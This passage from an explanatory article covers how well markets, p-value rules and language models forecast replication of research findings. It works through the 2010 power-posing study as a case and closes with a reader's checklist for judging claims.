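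The best model had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model identifies. Predicting success every time would score 78% if success counts as the positive outcome, because nine of the 14 studies had replicated. The models' training data may also have included text about these studies.

Leakage can be hard to remove. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examined forecasts of whether large cancer trials would be completed. The language models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes. Testing them only on trials with recently posted results did not solve this, because the outcomes may have been known before the results were posted. A simpler statistical model got most of its skill from a trial registry field that recorded the outcome. On outcomes dated after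 the language models' training had ended, the best language model still showed some real skill, with an AUC of about 0.72.

When a language model reanalysed published data in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), it reached the original conclusion for 95% of the studies that people had also reanalysed, compared with 83% for the people. The model may have analysed the data more faithfully, or it may have remembered what the papers concluded. One check is to ask a model for the published effect size without showing it the data.

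The Challenge largely avoided leakage in its first round because nobody had yet published the outcomes. The claims used in that round are no longer a fair test for models trained after SCORE published its results in April 2026, so testing each new generation of models requires new replications.

### P-values

The original p-value is one of the best predictors of replication. If a result has a p-value of 0.05 and the estimated effect is exactly right, a replication with the same sample size has a 50% chance of being significant. The real chance is usually lower, because significant results tend to be overestimates.

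Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, worked out how much lower. For each of three sets of studies, they used the original results to estimate how true effects vary in size, correcting for publication bias. They then considered all the true effects that could have produced a given p-value and averaged the power of a same-sized replication, giving more weight to the likelier effects:

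| Original p-value | Economics experiments | Psychology | Social science in *Nature* and *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

By these estimates, the invented walking study, with a p-value of 0.025, would have a 22% to 37% chance of replicating with the same number of people. A larger replication would have a better chance. Lowering the p-value from 0.10 to the 0.05 threshold adds only three to six percentage points. An economics experiment would need a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating.

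Vu and Faridani tested their p-value method on 70 studies that prediction markets had also covered, adjusting for the size of each replication. The method had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The method did better in economics, the markets did better for the *Nature* and *Science* studies, and they tied in psychology. The overall difference is too small to show which is better. Traders could see the p-value and everything else in the paper, so their additional knowledge seems to have added little.

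An even simpler rule, based only on p-values, does almost as well. In the combined data that Chandrashekar and colleagues cite, 74% of results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been correct between 72% and 74% of the time, about as often as the markets. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* also reports that such rules perform nearly as well as markets but often fail.

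Most of this evidence comes from experiments in psychology and economics. SCORE covered a wider range of research, and teams in the first round of the Challenge had p-values for many of SCORE's claims but still did no better than if they had given every claim a 50% chance of replicating. A p-value may be a weaker guide in non-experimental studies, where a biased comparison can produce a tiny p-value. It also means less if the researchers found it by trying many specifications, a possibility that Vu and Faridani's calculation leaves out.

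### Effect size and sample size

Sample size alone has been a poor predictor of replication, though psychologists put a lot of trust in large samples. In *Challenging the N-Heuristic*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 307 psychology findings that other researchers had tried to replicate. Replication success had a correlation of −0.02 with the original sample size and 0.21 with the original effect size. Yet when they asked 215 psychologists to rate methodological criteria for judging whether a study would replicate, sample size ranked as the most important. It was also the only feature that clearly swayed journalists in the experiment on made-up psychology studies.

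Larger samples give more statistical power, but researchers tend to use them to study smaller effects. In these data, sample size and effect size were correlated at −0.49. When Li and colleagues put both into the same model, each predicted successful replication.

Sample size and effect size together determine the p-value. A study with 64 people per group and an effect size (d) of 0.4 has about the same p-value as one with 256 per group and a d of 0.2. A reader who looks only at sample size would trust the second study more, although the evidence that an effect exists is about equally strong in both. Sample size is still useful for comparing two studies that report the same effect size, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how large the effect is.

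Effect size is a weak predictor too. It explained only about 3% more of the variation in replication success than the study's design did. Studies that tested the same people under each condition replicated more often than studies that compared different groups.

### Surprise and topic

Surprising results are less likely to replicate. Hoogeveen and colleagues tested whether a finding's plausibility predicts whether it will replicate, and laypeople who knew only what a study had claimed predicted the outcome correctly more often than chance. The Psychologist, a British magazine, quotes their conclusion that "counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate". The model of 14,000 psychology papers also gave lower scores to research with more media attention, which fits this pattern.

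A claim is surprising if it seemed unlikely before the study, and the p-value adds partly separate information about how strongly the data support it. This may be why people's accuracy in predicting replication rose from 59% to 67% when they learned the strength of the evidence. Surprising claims with p-values just below 0.05 warrant the most doubt.

Knowing the research field is much less useful. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found that no field in SCORE did consistently better than the others. Education had the highest replication rate but the lowest rate of reproducing the published numbers (25%). Economics had the lowest replication rate but nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%).

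### Passing one test says little about the others

Abatayo and colleagues also compared SCORE's three checks (replicability, reproducibility and robustness) with each other. The pairwise correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. One of these correlations is probably misleading, because whether a claim was tested for robustness depended partly on whether its numbers had been reproduced. Forecasts by people and machines had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication, with a range of −0.10 to 0.47.

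Other possible signs of credibility did worse, with a median correlation of 0.08 with the three checks, ignoring direction. If half of all claims had a certain feature and half of all claims replicated, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54% of claims with the feature replicated, compared with 46% of those without it. The strongest correlation was 0.55.

A single replication can miss a real effect, and five reanalysts try only a small sample of the possible analyses. This noise lowers every measured correlation, so the true correlations may be stronger. But even with perfect measurement, the three checks would not be interchangeable, because each tests for a different fault.

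### What a 73% accurate forecast is worth

Suppose a forecaster is right about 73% of the claims that will replicate and 73% of those that won't. A forecast of success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7, and a forecast of failure has a ratio of 0.37. The effect depends on the chance of replication that the reader started with:

| Chance before the forecast | After a forecast of success | After a forecast of failure |
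|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 14% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 92% | 60% |

If a claim starts at 30%, a favourable forecast therefore raises it only to around 50%. An unfavourable forecast is more useful in practice, because it gives the reader good reason to ignore the claim until someone tests it.

Forecasters are rarely as good at identifying results that will fail to replicate as they are at identifying those that will succeed. Markets tend to be optimistic, so they predict most of the successes but miss many of the failures. Suppose 57% of claims replicate, and a market correctly predicts 90% of the successes and half of the failures. Its overall accuracy is 73%. A forecast of success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, which raises a claim's probability of replicating from 30% to 44%. A forecast of failure has a ratio of 0.2, which lowers it from 30% to 8%. An optimistic market's forecasts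 of failure are therefore more informative than its forecasts of success.

Forecasters have usually seen the p-value, so a reader who has already lowered their estimate because p was 0.04 would count the p-value twice by also applying the full ratio for a pessimistic forecast.

A successful replication is much stronger evidence than a favorable forecast. With 80% power, a significant result in the original direction is 32 times as likely if the effect is real as if there is none, and would raise the chance that a claim is true from 30% to 93%. Forecasts are more useful for deciding which claims to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 experiments would replicate, then used the prices to choose which ones to repeat. A funder could also choose claims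 that would affect policy or treatment and have forecasts near 50%, where a replication would resolve the most doubt.

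## How would these tests have judged one famous paper, on power posing?

Most new papers have neither a forecast nor a replication, so readers have to combine the cues themselves. A 2010 paper on "power posing" is good practice because it drew four claims from one experiment, and other researchers have since tested all of them. The claims about hormones and risk-taking failed those tests. The claim that expansive postures make people feel more powerful has held up much better, although researchers still dispute what it means.

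### The experiment

In *Power Posing*, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) randomly assigned 42 people to hold either two expansive poses or two closed ones, for a minute each. In one expansive pose, people put their feet up on a desk. In the closed poses, they kept their limbs close to their bodies. An experimenter arranged each person's body, supposedly to test where to place electrodes for a heart recording.

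Participants then chose between keeping $2 and rolling a die for an even chance of $4 or nothing. They also rated how "powerful" and "in charge" they felt on a scale of 1 to 4. The team measured testosterone and cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva taken before the poses and about 17 minutes afterward.

| Outcome | Expansive poses | Closed poses | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone | Rose | Fell | 0.34 | 0.045 |
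| Cortisol | Fell | Rose | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| Took the gamble | 86% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.049 |
| Felt power | 2.57 | 1.83 | 0.44 | 0.004 |

The paper gives only upper limits for the p-values, such as "p < .05", but readers can calculate the exact values from its test statistics. It also briefly mentions a second study, in which 49 people tried additional poses. That study found the same effects on gambling and feelings, again with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but the paper reports no hormone results from it.

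### A reader's estimate in 2010

Publication in *Psychological Science*, a leading peer-reviewed journal, is weak evidence for the result. A likelihood ratio of 1.2, as in the earlier illustration of peer review, seems reasonable. The authors worked at Columbia and Harvard, which adds almost nothing, though the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, mentioned both universities in the subtitle of *Powerful Posturing*, its announcement of the paper. The subtitle also said that a change of posture "literally makes people more powerful".

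The claims are surprising, which counts strongly against them. It would be remarkable if two minutes of posing changed people's hormones, so 10% is a fair starting chance of being true for the hormone and gambling claims. The claim about feelings is less surprising and could start at 30%, because the paper cites earlier studies in which hunched postures and facial movements affected people's moods.

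The sample was so small that an observed d had to be about 0.62 or more to be significant. If the true d were 0.5, the study would have had about 35% power. A p-value of exactly 0.045 would then be about 3.5 times as likely as it would be if there were no effect. A p-value of 0.010 would be about 9 times as likely, and one of 0.004 about 15 times.

The lack of a preregistered plan also points downwards, because the paper shows signs of flexibility. The team controlled for sex throughout and for each hormone when analysing the other. A footnote says that it also excluded three extreme hormone readings. Halving the odds to allow for a possible specification search gives these estimates:

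| | Testosterone | Cortisol | Gambling | Felt power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Starting odds | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| p-value, given the small sample | × 3.5 | × 9 | × 3 | × 15 |
| No plan, flexible analysis | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Peer review | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Famous universities | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Final odds | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
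| Chance that the effect is real | 19% | 38% | 17% | 79% |

The starting chances and the allowance for search are judgements, and knowing what happened next may sway a reader today. If search had raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 30%, dividing the odds by six would be fairer than dividing them by two, and the estimates would fall to 7%, 17%, 6% and 56%. Under either assumption, a careful reader would have doubted the hormone and gambling claims and thought the claim about feelings more likely true than false.

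A reader with a calculator could also have found a problem with the gambling result. The percentages mean that 19 of the 22 people in expansive poses gambled, compared with 12 of the 20 in closed ones. An ordinary chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.052, not 0.049, so the result just misses significance. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, gives 0.08.

### The replication with 200 people

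Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, which gave them over 95% power to detect effects as large as the original ones. Participants got their posing instructions from a computer, so the experimenter didn't know which poses they held.

People in expansive poses again felt more powerful (d = 0.34, p = 0.017). But they gambled slightly less than the others (d = −0.18), and their testosterone changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted (d = −0.20). Cortisol changed in the predicted direction, but by much less than in the original study (d = −0.16). None of the last three differences was statistically significant.

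The testosterone result is about 20 times as likely if there is no true effect as if there is an effect of d = 0.2 in the predicted direction. That alone would cut the reader's 19% to about 1%. The gambling result is similarly strong evidence. The cortisol evidence is weaker, because the replication rules out an effect as large as the original's but not a small one.

The team had planned for 100 participants and added another 100 after seeing the first results. Testing twice raises the chance of a false positive, so the p-value of 0.017 for felt power is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The second test can't explain why the other effects failed to appear.

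The replication's procedure differed from the original's in several ways. Participants held each pose for three minutes instead of one, and they knew the study concerned posture, hormones and behaviour. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the participants who had found the poses comfortable, and the results hardly changed. They also pointed to published studies that had found effects despite similar differences, so none of the differences was an obvious reason for the failure to replicate.

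### Two p-curves

The original authors replied with a list of 33 published studies that supported effects of posture. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) asked whether selective reporting alone could have produced that list. They used p-curve, a method they had helped to develop, which uses only significant p-values. If an effect doesn't exist, those p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If it exists and studies have 80% power, about 72% of them should be below 0.01 and only 4% above 0.04.

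The list yielded 24 usable p-values. A quarter of them were above 0.04, slightly more than the fifth that an even spread would give. The studies' estimated average power was 5%, the value expected if there were no effect, and the 90% confidence interval had an upper limit of 14%. Simmons and Simonsohn noted that the true effects might be tiny rather than zero, but they did not expect direct replications of these studies to succeed.

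Amy Cuddy, Jack Schultz and Nathan Fosse responded with a p-curve of 55 studies, published in 2018, and concluded that the literature did contain real evidence. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn objected in *Outliers*, a 2017 post on their blog Data Colada, that four of the studies had extreme p-values and mostly didn't belong in the analysis. In one of them, physical therapists pressed down on a colleague's arm, and slouching made the arm weaker for purely mechanical reasons.

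The choice of p-values matters too. Montoya, Kershaw and Jurgens (2024), in *The inconsistency of p-curve*, point out that the original power-posing paper contributed a p-value of 0.045 to the first p-curve only because it listed testosterone first. Had it listed cortisol first, the value would have been much smaller. They ran every possible combination of p-values and concluded that p-curve was too unreliable to settle such questions. Simmons and Simonsohn had also run a second p-curve that included 12 alternative p-values, and got very similar results.

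The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. When Cuddy's team split its 55 studies by outcome, it found evidence for effects on feelings of power and on emotions, but not on the group of outcomes that included behaviour and hormones. The critics' separate p-curve for feelings of power leaned towards a real effect, although it had only seven results and didn't quite meet their own standard.

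### Carney's account of the analysis

In September 2016 Dana Carney, the first author, posted a statement saying that she no longer believed the effects were real. Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reprints it in full. It describes several choices that readers of the paper could not have known about:

- The team tested about 25 people, then 10, 7 and 5 more, checking the gambling result along the way. If there is no effect, four checks like these roughly double the false-positive rate.
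- Two versions of the chi-squared test gave p-values of 0.052 and 0.05, and the team reported the smaller one. Carney had read that this version was better for small samples.
- The team asked many questions about power and reported the ones that "worked".
- The experimenters who ran the main study knew the hypothesis.

Carney also pointed out that participants learned at once whether they had won the gamble, which was a design flaw because winning can raise testosterone. At even odds, about 9 or 10 of the 22 people in expansive poses would have won, compared with 6 of the 20 in closed ones. So even if the rise in testosterone was real, winning might have caused it rather than the pose.

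In *Revisiting the Power Pose Effect*, Credé and Phillips (2017) reached a similar conclusion from the data. They reran the analysis with other reasonable ways of handling outliers, controls and outcomes, and found that both hormone results depended heavily on these choices.

Carney told Retraction Watch that the team had worked in good faith and that the paper should not be retracted (*Yes, "power pose" study is flawed, but shouldn't be retracted*, 2016). Checking results during data collection was common in 2010, and her statement says it seemed like a way to save money.

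The felt-power result was among those Carney called p-hacked, but it is the one that other researchers have replicated, so signs of specification search don't prove that a claim is false.

### A claim that specialists expected to fail

In 2017 a journal published seven preregistered studies of power posing. Carney reviewed all the submissions. *Power poses* (Jonas, Cesario and colleagues, 2017) summarises the results. None of the studies, including three that looked at risk-taking, found the effects it had predicted on behaviour or hormones. Most found something in their exploratory analyses, but those findings need separate tests.

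The editors and researchers also looked over the results for felt power and would have guessed that there was no overall effect there either. But when a team including two of them, Kai Jonas and Joseph Cesario, pooled the studies that had measured felt power, it found a small but reliable effect. Carney co-authored the article that reported this finding.

This was an informal guess rather than a recorded forecast, but it shows how specialists can be too sceptical. Suppose the true d is 0.2 and six studies each have 100 people per group. Each study has a 29% chance of a significant result, so there is a 76% chance that no more than two of the six will get one. Someone counting successes would see that as failure, but pooling all 1,200 people gives a 93% chance of a significant result.

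Recorded forecasts are sometimes wrong too. Chandrashekar and colleagues described the predictions for their 28 classic findings as "far from perfect". If a reader gives many claims a 19% chance and has judged them well, nearly one in five will still turn out to be true.

### Cuddy's defence

Cuddy, in *The State of the Science*, argues that it is wrong to say power posing has been "debunked", because the effect on feelings has survived tests by sceptics. She is right that many accounts of the affair leave this out. The largest meta-analysis, by Robert Körner and colleagues in 2022, combined 88 studies of 9,779 people. Its average effect across all outcomes was 0.35 standard deviations, according to Neuroscience News' *If You Stand Like Superman or Wonder Woman, Would You Feel Stronger?*

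Even the effect on feelings of power doesn't appear in every study. Kristopher Smith and Coren Apicella tested 247 men who had just won or lost a physical contest. They found no overall effect of pose on hormones, risk-taking or feelings of power, as Pacific Standard's *Power Poses May Not Work After All* reports.

The meaning of the effect on feelings is also unclear. Participants may report what they think the researcher wants to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. Lakens (2026), in *Evaluating Dr. Cuddy's Claim that the Debunking of Power Posing is a Myth*, notes that the effect is larger when the same people try both kinds of pose and when there is no cover story, both of which make the study's purpose easier to guess.

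Lakens's most striking example comes from a study of 108 German schoolchildren, which Cuddy cites in support. After posing for a minute, children in the expansive group more often chose a picture of a good relationship with their teacher. Lakens concludes that this must be a demand effect, since a pose can't change that relationship. His conclusion is probably too strong, because a better mood could also make a child remember the teacher more fondly.

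It is also unclear whether expansive poses help. Few studies included a group that held neither kind of pose, so the difference may arise because closed poses make people feel worse, as Körner told idw, a German science news service. Cuddy acknowledges that another meta-analysis suggested this. If so, someone who would otherwise stand normally before a job interview might gain little from an expansive pose.

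Cuddy no longer makes any claim about hormones. She argues that commercial laboratories get very different readings from the same saliva, so both the original results and the failed replications are unreliable. Noisy measurements make a failed replication less informative, but they are an equally good reason to doubt the original. Later work has not supported the claim. In *Repeatedly adopting power postures does not affect hormonal correlates of dominance*, people posed three times for two minutes each, and their testosterone and cortisol still did not differ between the groups.

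Behaviour is the most disputed part. Cuddy accepts that the gambling result has not replicated consistently, and says nine experiments failed to find it. She argues that posture affects a broader tendency to approach challenges, and the 2022 meta-analysis did find an effect on behaviour. But Körner and Schütz, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, say in a summary for other psychologists that it remains unclear whether poses can change what people do.

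Lakens says none of the studies Cuddy cites comes close to the 184 people a study would need for 80% power, even if effects on behaviour were as large as the effect on feelings (0.37). He also found that she had misdescribed some of the studies. One that she lists as partial support for an effect on risk-taking found no difference in risk-taking between the two poses. Another paper on her list doesn't appear to exist.

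Cuddy also says that critics bullied her and that some researchers were warned not to publish favourable results. She says one unpublished study replicated three of the four original hormone findings in a sample more than four times as large. If she is right, publication bias has worked against power posing as well as for it. But readers cannot assess that study without seeing it, and the preregistered studies of 2017 were published regardless of their results.

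### Ten minutes of checks

These checks are ordered by how much they would have helped with power posing, most helpful first. A reader short of time can stop after the first three.

1. **List the claims separately.** The 2010 paper made four, and one of them fared much better than the others. "Is power posing real?" has no single answer.
2. **Search for a larger test.** Enter the topic with "replication", "preregistered" or "meta-analysis", and start with the biggest study. From March 2015, this would have turned up the experiment with 200 people. Don't just count successes and failures, because that is how specialists missed the effect on felt power.
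3. **Find the p-value for each claim.** The testosterone and gambling results were just under 0.05, and neither replicated. Felt power, at 0.004, did. Cortisol is a warning against relying on this alone, since its p-value was 0.010.
4. **Divide 4 by the square root of the number of participants.** For a study with two equal groups, this gives roughly the smallest d that can be significant. For 42 people it is 0.62, well above the 0.37 later estimated for felt power, so any significant result was bound to be exaggerated.
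5. **Look for a plan, then read the footnotes.** Without a preregistration, look for exclusions, control variables and unexplained choices of outcome. The power-posing paper mentioned its excluded readings only in a footnote, and it did not mention the unused questions about power at all.
6. **Recalculate one result.** Percentages and group sizes are enough for a free online calculator. Here they turn 0.049 into 0.052.
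7. **Ask who could have guessed the hypothesis.** Participants can adjust their answers to a question about feelings, and an experimenter who knows what should happen can influence them. This is the main remaining doubt about felt power.
8. **Write down a percentage.** Do it before looking at the authors' universities or the press coverage, which would have been no help in 2010. An estimate of 19% leaves room for a later study to change the reader's mind, as the pooled results did for the researchers who had expected to find nothing.
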